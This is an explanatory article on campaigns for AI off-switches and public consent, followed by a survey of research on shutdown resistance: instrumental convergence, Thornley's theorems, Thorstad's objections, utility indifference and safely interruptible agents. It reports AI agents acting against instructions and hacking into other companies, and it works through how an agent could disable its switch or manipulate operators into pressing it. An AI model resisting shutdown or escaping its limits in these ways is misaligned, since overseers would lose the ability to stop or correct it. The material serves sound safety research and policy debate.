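# Calls for an AI off-switch and for human consent before AI is expanded or replaces people

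## What is being asked for, and by whom

An AI off-switch is any arrangement that lets authorised people promptly stop an AI system from running or acting. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a "kill switch". Campaigners, trade unions, legislators and some AI developers want every powerful system to have one. Many of them also want companies and governments to obtain people's agreement before they extend AI into new areas or hand human jobs and decisions over to it. An off-switch matters once a system is running and doing something it should not. Consent would be sought earlier, and people could withhold it even from a system that works exactly as its makers intend.

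Both demands appear in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles that a coalition of American religious groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners launched on 4 March 2026. Its off-switch clause would require powerful systems to have "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down". A separate clause would forbid designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration addresses consent under the heading of democratic authority over major transitions. Decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life would need democratic support, and neither companies nor governments could make them by decree.

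The declaration's wording leaves much open. The off-switch clause gives the power to operators, which in practice mostly means the company that runs the system, and gives nobody else the right to order a stop. It sets no time limit for "promptly" and no threshold for "powerful". The clause on resisting shutdown closes a gap, since an off-switch is of little use if the system can disable it or has already copied itself elsewhere. "Democratic support" might mean a referendum, a statute, or just an elected government that still has its majority, and these could easily lead to opposite decisions about the same technology. Such vagueness is normal because the declaration is a statement of principles, not a draft law. The signatories commit themselves only to "the spirit" of the text, according to the copy distributed by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks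 from technology.

### Who signed, and what voters told the pollsters

Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes how the coalition wrote the text in a series of in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The signatories are an unusual political mix. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. By November 2026 the site listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The list of organisations repeats several names and includes some very small businesses, so the coalition's breadth is better evidence of its importance than the number of signatories.

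Some signatories added terms of their own. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the liability provisions would need more work before they could become policy. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, published a supplementary statement refusing to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable" and insisting that workers have a say in when and how employers adopt it. The declaration itself has no principle devoted to workers' say, so the supplement comes closest to an explicit demand for consent at work.

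The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) also tested public support for the principles, in an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19–20 February 2026 with a margin of error of 4.7 points. It found that 83% agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms for prompt shutdown, and 76% agreed that developers must not build systems that self-replicate, self-improve, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Asked to choose between keeping AI under human control, with the ability to stop it, and giving it more independence for the sake of speed and scale, 77% chose control and 11% independence. Support was lower among Trump voters than among Harris voters, but 73% of Trump voters still chose the coalition's vision over fast, lightly regulated development.

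These figures should be discounted somewhat. The Institute campaigns for the principles, and it put them to respondents in roughly the declaration's own words, without asking whether they would accept a slower or more expensive service in exchange for a switch. The 76% item combines four designs, so a respondent who objected only to AI control of nuclear weapons would count as an opponent of shutdown resistance. The Institute's two accounts of the poll also differ. In the launch announcement, the most popular principle is that humanity must remain in control of AI, at 83%. In the poll report, 83% is the figure for shutdown mechanisms, and human authority to override AI scores 85%. Even so, it is unlikely that most voters oppose an off-switch, and it is probably fair to say that about four in five like the idea when someone describes it to them. The poll report gives no figure for the clause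 on democratic authority, so it supports the off-switch demand much better than the consent demand.

### The other calls

One of the declaration's clauses comes from an earlier campaign by the same institute. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the idea has "strong public buy-in". The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October 2025. The statement's site later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

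Because both conditions must hold, the public could keep the prohibition in force even after scientists were satisfied about safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell, a signatory, as saying that the statement is "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and not a ban in the usual sense. That description fits only the scientific condition, because the public condition has nothing to do with whether safety measures are adequate. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Institute, made the consent argument more directly in the same release, saying that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

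Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has made the case for an off-switch on legal and technical grounds. In a December 2025 *Guardian* interview quoted in Landymore's *Drive to Survive*, he argued that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings", and that giving them rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". The law could then forbid people to use an off-switch that worked. The Croatian newspaper Večernji list reported that he compared giving AI rights to granting citizenship to extraterrestrials who might turn out to be hostile. He also told Robin Pomeroy of the World Economic Forum that people would be unable to "just pull the plug" on a system skilled enough at hacking to copy itself over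 many computers.

The call from inside the industry came nine months later, from Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Clark's BBC interview of 14 September 2026, in which the broadcaster's economics editor asked whether Anthropic could shut down its systems. Clark replied that most laboratories have ways to do so, and asked whether the law should require them to and whether the switch should be "verifiable by a third party". The declaration does not ask for such verification, without which a company's assurance that it has an off-switch is not worth much to outsiders. But Clark raised these only as questions and said that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" the matter, so headlines about mandatory kill switches made him sound firmer than he was.

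He said that behaviour researchers had previously seen in simulations had begun to appear in real systems. Over the summer, he said, AI agents, which use tools such as code, browsers and accounts to act with little human involvement, had coordinated with one another, sometimes acted against instructions, and hacked out of one company into others. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the German broadcaster DW wrote that OpenAI had lost control. "Loss of control" here means that an AI system acts outside its limits and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it.

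Anthropic's leaders have a commercial stake in how governments regulate AI. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

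Governments have wavered on whether AI needs a kill switch. When a Fox Business interviewer asked President Trump in April 2026 whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In September, he called warnings that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" while an AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress, according to Business Standard's *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*. In Britain, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a call from members of the upper house on 3 September. Eleven days later, *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had rejected the idea.

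The idea of switching off an intelligent machine is about as old as the idea of building one. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He seems to have assumed this might work, but said we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was less sure that a switch would be enough. Writing in *Science* in 1960, he warned that a machine may act so fast, and so irrevocably, that people lack the information to intervene before it has finished. He concluded that people should be quite certain, before starting such a machine, that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. Because an operator may have a switch but too little time to use it, the word "promptly" is an important part of the declaration's clause.

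### What it means to stop an AI system

"Kill switch" has meant several things, and some disagreements about it are over which meaning is intended. When 16 AI companies agreed to a "so-called kill switch" at a summit in Seoul, Fortune (2024) explained it as a policy of halting the development of their most advanced models in certain circumstances. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes something closer to a set of safety procedures than a physical switch. Clark had earlier told the BBC, in remarks about the pace of research that ThePrint reported, that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Halting research and blocking a product's release are both serious proposals, but neither stops a system that is already running, as an off-switch in the strict sense does.

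Such a switch would act on a trained model running on computer chips. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored like any other file. To run it, an operator copies the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of networked computers with its own power and cooling, and the chips use them to calculate each response. Many copies can run at once, in several data centres. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, including members of the public if the developer publishes the weights ("open weights"). An agent adds a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action.

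An operator can therefore intervene at several places and with different degrees of force. Throttling keeps a system running but slows it or narrows what it can do, for instance by limiting how many actions an agent may take in a minute. Suspending halts the system but keeps its working state, so it can resume where it left off. Shutting down ends the running processes and may lose unfinished work, but the weights remain in storage and the operator can start the model again. Deleting erases the weights, and is final only if nobody has another copy. The declaration asks for shutdown and does not mention deletion. The difference affects how readily people would use the power, because a mistaken deletion could destroy a model that took months and a great deal of money to train, while a mistaken suspension might lose an hour's work.

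Off-switches also vary in scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. If so, the product is a hard off-switch, meaning that it works without the agent's cooperation, as cutting off its computing power would. This is much stronger than telling an agent to stop and relying on it to obey.

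Even an off-switch that works can do damage. Stopping an agent may be worse than letting it finish if it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, or if it is running a factory's cooling. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which neither the stopped system nor whatever it was acting on does further harm.

A system shows shutdown resistance when it interferes with, delays or avoids its own shutdown, whatever the cause. The term is more careful than Bengio's "self-preservation", which suggests a motive. A system is interruptible if people can stop it and it has no incentive to prevent or provoke the stop. Corrigibility is the wider property of accepting correction from humans, including shutdown.

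### Notice, consultation and consent

"Right of consent" is shorthand for several proposals that would let people refuse some uses of AI, and is not a settled legal term. The campaign documents rarely use the language of consent. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* uses the word "consent" once, in a clause that would hold AI systems working in fields such as health, law or finance to the duties of those professions, including informed consent.

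Consent differs from notice and consultation in what happens when people say no. Suppose a city council wants an AI system to decide housing claims that its staff now decide. If the council owes its staff and residents only notice, it must tell them about the change, but their objections have no formal effect. If it owes them consultation, it must also hear their objections, and perhaps reply to them, but it may then go ahead. A refusal blocks the plan only if the council needs their consent. Politicians and employers often speak of "giving people a say", which could mean any of the three.

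It also matters who holds the right to refuse. The council's employees might hold it through their representatives. In some countries, employees already have something close to this in co-determination, a legal right to decide certain matters jointly with the employer. Each claimant might hold it individually, and insist on a human decision in their own case while the system handles everyone else's. Or the city's voters might hold it collectively, in which case a majority could impose the system on employees and claimants who object.

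The existing calls differ considerably by this measure. "Strong public buy-in" is a consent condition on paper, because the prohibition on superintelligence stays in place without it, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the public has bought in. The declaration's "democratic support" would amount to collective consent if it means a vote that can fail. The AFL-CIO's institute wants workers to have "a hand in shaping" the technology and asks for stronger collective bargaining, which is much more than notice but less than a veto.

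## Why an AI system might have reason to avoid being switched off

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would forbid developers from building systems that resist shutdown. Hardly anyone would build such a system on purpose, so the clause matters mainly if resistance can arise unintentionally. The usual argument that it can has three premises: an AI system pursues some goal, it will achieve less of that goal once it is off, and it can affect whether people switch it off. If all three are true, then, other things being equal, the system has a reason to keep itself running.

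*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), gave the argument its best-known early form. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include tendencies to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a one-line version about a chess program, which can't play good chess while it is off and so should try to stay on.

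A robot built only to win chess games wins none while unplugged, as Omohundro noted in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), so preventing the unplugging becomes a step towards winning. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine, but if a roboticist kept trying to unplug this one, it would do better by killing the roboticist, since a score that counts only chess has no penalty for murder. The danger comes entirely from what the goal leaves out. Philosophers call self-preservation an instrumental goal here because it is useful for achieving something else, and they speak of "instrumental convergence" because it is useful for many different goals.

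Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He defended it around 2019 in an online debate with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a passage in which Russell imagined an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that disables the human. He said the agent will press the button, however small the chance that the human would have switched it off. LeCun thought this could happen only if people who were clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them crude objectives without safeguards.

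### A worked example

Suppose a system scores 100 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its average score will be 80. If it disables the switch, it loses 5 points for the time and effort but is certain to finish, so it scores 95. A system that picks the action with the higher average score will disable the switch.

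If disabling the switch loses the system 25 points instead, it ends up with 75 and does better by leaving the switch alone, even though its goal is unchanged. In general, a system gains by tampering when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of finishing is greater than the points it loses by tampering. Here, that means a loss of less than 20. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only when tampering loses the system nothing, as in his toy model. With a 1% chance of shutdown, disabling the switch would be worth at most 1 point. Raising the value of finishing gives the system more reason to tamper. If finishing were worth 1,000 points, the system would gain by disabling the switch even if doing so lost it 150.

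Being switched off scores zero because a system that is off completes nothing. The calculation involves no fear of death and would be the same for a system with no feelings, just as a route planner avoids a closed road without fearing it.

However, the example gives no weight to what people want. If the system lost 30 points for overriding an operator, on top of the 5, disabling the switch would yield 65 and the system would leave it alone. Russell accepts this. His claim concerns what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. According to the notes to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, a machine would accept shutdown if its objective were to do what people want and it had to learn what that is from their behaviour.

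Some goals do not require a system to stay on. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two systems with the same goal, where the weaker one might best serve that goal by destroying itself and leaving the stronger one to pursue it. Such a case may not be unusual, since developers regularly retire a model in favour of a more capable one. If the successor will do the same job better, shutting down the old model does not hinder the goal.

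### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves similar results from weaker assumptions, which don't require the system to add up expected scores. The problem is to design an agent that can be shut down with a button and otherwise pursues its goals competently. When Thornley writes that an agent "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

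For many systems the problem doesn't arise. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no idea that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them, so its preferences make no difference. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the button and can interfere with it. Such an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it, and each choice changes the probability that the button goes down. In the worked example, leaving the switch alone meant a 20% chance of shutdown and disabling it meant none. Thornley's first theorem leaves out the cost of tampering, and makes six assumptions about the agent:

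- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer (Option Set Independence).
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (Transitivity).
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts would follow (Backward Induction).
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, and a correspondingly lower chance of B (Better Chances).
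- It doesn't care if probability moves between prospects to which it is indifferent (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers that the button be pressed, it will reliably try to cause the press. This is because tampering makes the preferred outcome more likely, and the proof assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering.

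An agent might have reason to cause its own shutdown if it expects to do worse by continuing to run. For example, a trading program might lose a point for every dollar it loses and score zero while it is off. If it predicts a loss tomorrow, it would gain by alarming its operators into switching it off tonight. The operators would have lost control of the off-switch, as they would with an agent that refuses to stop, because they would be pressing it in response to the program's forecast rather than for their own reasons.

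Nothing in the theorem implies that an agent with no preference either way would interfere with the button. Thornley's second theorem is about how rare such a lack of preference would be. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the assumption that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music may still be torn after the law firm offers another $100 a year. That person has a preferential gap, because if they had been exactly indifferent, any improvement to the law career would have made them prefer it. Under the three assumptions, an agent with no preference between X and Y prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

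Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long run and find from 0 to 5 facts in either, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run, because it prefers 3 facts to 2 in a long run. The same reasoning applies to every short run, so the agent can lack a preference between each one and at most one long run, or in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the shorter or the longer run, and so may have reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley admits that the example is simplified, since a useful agent need only prefer more facts in general. Even so, the more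 finely an agent discriminates between outcomes, the more often it will have a preference about its own shutdown.

Tampering with the button usually requires an agent to give something up, as in the worked example, and that might deter it. Thornley's third theorem is about how much an agent would be willing to give up. It again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and that the agent cares only about when shutdown comes and how much it achieves at each step. It also assumes patience, meaning that the agent will sometimes accept less now in exchange for more later.

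Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow, which is a modest requirement for a useful researcher. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down after finding today's 50 facts and idling through tomorrow before shutting down. By Transitivity, it then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 facts today and then shutting down. It would therefore give up all of today's work to keep running tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

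Thornley's proof covers only which sequences of results the agent prefers. The agent will act on that preference only if it knows of a way to tamper with the button that requires no more sacrifice than it is willing to make. Thornley says designers might rely on impatient agents if they could make tampering require a larger sacrifice than those agents would accept. But agents that care little about the future are not much good at long projects. He finds the same trade-off with discrimination, since an agent that barely distinguishes good results from bad ones may well leave its button alone, but few people would pay for it. A safe but useless design doesn't solve the problem, because developers would be tempted to build useful agents that aren't safe.

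The easiest assumption to challenge is that the agent has nothing against tampering with the button, since developers could try to train it to dislike tampering. Thornley replies that nobody could be confident the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only to avoid the ways of blocking it that developers had tested. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or get another agent to do the blocking. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent met an opportunity much larger than any in its training. He concludes that an aversion to tampering can be at most part of a solution.

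The theorems are conditional, so they don't predict that any existing system will resist shutdown. Designers can use the theorems' assumptions as a checklist, because any agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button must violate at least one of them. Thornley found no assumption that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate and whose violation would clearly help, though he is working on agents that violate Completeness.

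### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges a larger argument that relies on Thornley's proofs, though he doesn't dispute the proofs themselves. People who fear that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, are often told that someone would simply switch it off, and they reply that this may be hard. Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that it would be hard in the cases that matter, where a system's actions are about to lead to catastrophe and people ask it to stop. He expects even sceptics to grant that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

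He also doubts that resistance is always undesirable, so he defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. Unlike Thornley, he doesn't require that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to do terrible damage would be behaving well if it encouraged people to stop it. This seems right. A program controlling a chemical reactor perhaps ought to ignore a stop command from an intruder, or finish a cooling cycle before it obeys a legitimate one. But if the system decides when an exception applies, the switch fails when the system's judgement is unsound, which is when operators most need it. It would be safer to put the exceptions outside the system, for instance by checking who sent the command. People also want an off-switch for problems much smaller than catastrophes, such as an agent deleting a company's customer records.

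Thorstad's second objection is that even if AI systems maximise something, they may have many goals at once, and these could include respect for people's wishes. Shutdown can be bad for one goal without being bad for the whole set. This happened in the worked example when overriding an operator carried a 30-point penalty. An older blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), goes further by expressing scepticism about treating the AI of its day as "goal seeking systems" at all.

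A language model probably doesn't have one stable goal across conversations, but the instrumental argument doesn't require one. An agent on a long assignment acts as if it had a goal until the assignment ends, and shutdown can interrupt it before then. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to committees and companies, which don't have single minds either. The objection about mixed goals is harder to answer, because it depends on what the other goals are and how much they weigh. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, while Thorstad thinks that defenders of the catastrophe argument have yet to make this case. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that Russell, LeCun and the others had overlooked the real question, which is how probable such behaviour is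 given what one believes about the system's objective.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed a version of that question in 2023, in a theorem that Thorstad examines. They suppose that training leaves a system with some reward function, a rule for scoring the states it can be in, and that all the functions for which its training behaviour was optimal are equally likely. The system then enters a new situation in which one option shuts it down and others lead to states it can return to repeatedly. If a reward function makes shutdown the best option, swapping the score for being off with the score for one of those repeatable states produces a function under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the system gives enough weight to the future. Each additional repeatable state allows another such swap, so with enough of these states, nearly all the candidate functions make some other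 option better than shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. He is probably right, and without that assumption we can't infer much from the theorem about what real systems will do. But models may still generalise well about theft and badly about shutdown if their training contains many examples of theft and few of shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts the suggestion that developers should include more examples of shutdown requests.

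Thorstad opens his reply to Thornley with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it but drops it when asked to. Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem captures only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request could change the agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. It also makes any later tampering an act of disobedience, which an agent that respects people's wishes would see as a reason not to tamper.

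Both effects depend on the agent's goals. If a request to stop raises the chance of shutdown from 20% to 90%, the earlier system, which scores 100 for finishing and nothing for anything else, now gets 10 from leaving the switch alone and still gets 95 from disabling it. The request has made resistance much more attractive. A system that also counted disobedience as a loss of 100 would get −5 from disabling the switch, so it would comply. Thorstad recognizes this, and says his opponents would have to defend the assumption that future systems will be confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. He thinks a system that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog is sometimes disobedient, but "he will not eat me". The comparison is a bit generous, because people have been breeding dogs for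 thousands of years and Thorstad can physically restrain his.

Thorstad also argues that resistance in some situations does not justify a forecast of catastrophe. In the leading experiment he discusses, models solved mathematics problems and could not have caused serious harm. A forecast would need evidence that systems capable of causing a catastrophe would resist even a clear and urgent request to shut down. He adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so many agents would have a reason to avoid it.

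That last point is weaker than it looks, because systems on the verge of causing a catastrophe would not be a random sample of all systems. A system gets into that position either because it doesn't realise what it is doing or because its goals give little weight to the result. A warning might well stop the first kind of system but would not stop the second. Still, this argument only describes what such a system would be like. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one, so Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence stands on that question.

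The case for an off-switch does not depend on the forecast. It is enough that capable agents may sometimes gain by evading a stop and that, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), engineers have made progress on resistance but have not reached a robust solution. The likelihood of the worst cases still affects how much performance developers should give up to prevent them. Thorstad worries that an exaggerated fear of resistance has already led researchers to propose training methods that make agents safer to stop but considerably less useful.

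## Designs for systems that accept being stopped

A chess program that counts nothing but chess gains by staying on, so the obvious repair is to change what it counts. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed what a repair would have to achieve for an agent with a shutdown button:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
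- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds new agents or programs only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
- In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions, and they advised against the simplest one, a penalty for tampering like the 30 points in the earlier worked example. If an agent would gain by misleading its programmers but loses points for whatever they have defined as deception, it has an incentive to find ways of misleading them that the definition misses. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They thought it better to build an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

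### Paying the agent for being shut down

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as success, it would have no reason to do this, so the explosives would still work.

To achieve this, Armstrong links the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and changes the AI's score u only in the worlds where the event occurs:

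new score = u − (average u if the event occurs) + (average u if it does not)

Both averages cover worlds with the same history up to the event. If the AI expects a score of 50 without the explosion and 0 with it, the change adds 50 to every world with an explosion, so the AI expects 50 either way. Someone can make this change without understanding the AI's plans, but they must be able to read and edit its score.

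Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a shutdown button. Let N be the score for normal work and S a score that rewards shutting down properly. The agent gets N if nobody presses the button and S + f if someone does, where

f = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

and E[ ] is the average that the agent expects. This compensating term gives the agent what it would have earned by working and takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. It depends on what the agent did before the press but not on what it does afterwards, so once someone has pressed the button, the agent can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

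In the earlier example, where finishing was worth 100, the system got 80 by leaving the switch alone and 95 by disabling it. With compensation, a shutdown is also worth 100, so the system gets 100 by leaving the switch alone and still gets 95 by disabling it.

A fixed bonus for shutting down would be much harder to get right than the compensating term. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up some of its normal score to prevent the button from being pressed if the bonus is too small, or to get it pressed if the bonus is too large. In the second case, it might do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. The right bonus also changes with the agent's prospects, for instance if it wins a lottery, and the compensating term adjusts to those changes while a fixed bonus does not.

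However, an agent with this score has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that including a stop function reduces its normal score from 100 to 99, and that S is 0 if the machines halt safely after someone presses the button and −1,000 if they don't. If the agent includes the function, the compensation is 99, and it gets 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it leaves the function out, the compensation is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so it gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 after a press, the same as without one. The agent therefore leaves the function out, because 100 is more than 99.

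The compensating term cancels the whole penalty for the runaway machines. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent saves and however large the penalty is. By the same reasoning, the agent would not spend a second of working time repairing its own switch. Until someone presses the switch, the agent behaves exactly like one that believes no one will, and so has no use for it. An entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Utility indifference*, treats the minus sign in front of the shutdown score as a warning in itself.

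Compensation can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from watching the toss is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Its expected score without a press is then 10, and the compensation raises its score after a press to 10 as well, so it builds the arm. More seriously, it might manipulate programmers who tend to shut it down just when it has had what it scores as very good news. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault, but they found the problem of the neglected switch harder to solve.

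Armstrong expected that an AI that changed its own score would keep the adjustment, since the adjustment would not normally put the AI at a disadvantage, but he warned that nothing guarantees this.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

Compensation assumes that designers can write down how the agent is scored and calculate the score it expects. Many systems instead learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each action and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Such a system may learn to avoid interruptions even if it started with no information about the button.

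*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside for a box therefore brings an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. By shutting the robot down to keep it dry, the operators have unintentionally changed its task.

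Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own behaviour. When an operator presses the button, an override makes the agent follow a fixed routine, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. Whether this distorts what the agent learns depends on how it estimates the future. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each a forecast of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

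- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose r is 0, γ is 0.9, and the best action in the next situation is worth 10, but an interruption forces the agent into an action worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9, the same as without the interruption, while Sarsa's is 0. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate will settle around 4.5, and the agent will tend to avoid places where people interrupt it. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, corrects this with a small change, using an action that the agent's own policy would have picked instead of the one that the override forced on it.

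Orseau and Armstrong prove that, with enough experience, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that never stops trying every action in every situation. Assuming that every situation can be reached from every other excludes irreversible damage, and preventing such damage is the main reason for wanting an off-switch. Because the agent must keep trying every action, the button must sometimes fail during learning. If it always worked, the agent could never try the actions that interruptions prevent. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the probability that a press works at step t is 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable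 but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

They also extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent. This is a useful counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. But the theorem concerns bias that comes from learning, and it assumes the designers have chosen the right reward. It also leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of estimates, can easily be made safe. Developers mostly use such methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so the guarantee does not extend to current agents.

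Ignoring interruptions is not always desirable. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that its operators stop for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It should leave its work in good order beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it won't be interrupted has no reason to. They suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Both approaches try to make shutdown irrelevant to the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a person's decision to press the switch as information. The robot's only aim is to benefit a particular human, but it is unsure what would benefit her. It is considering an action worth u to her, where u may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait, letting her allow the action or switch the robot off.

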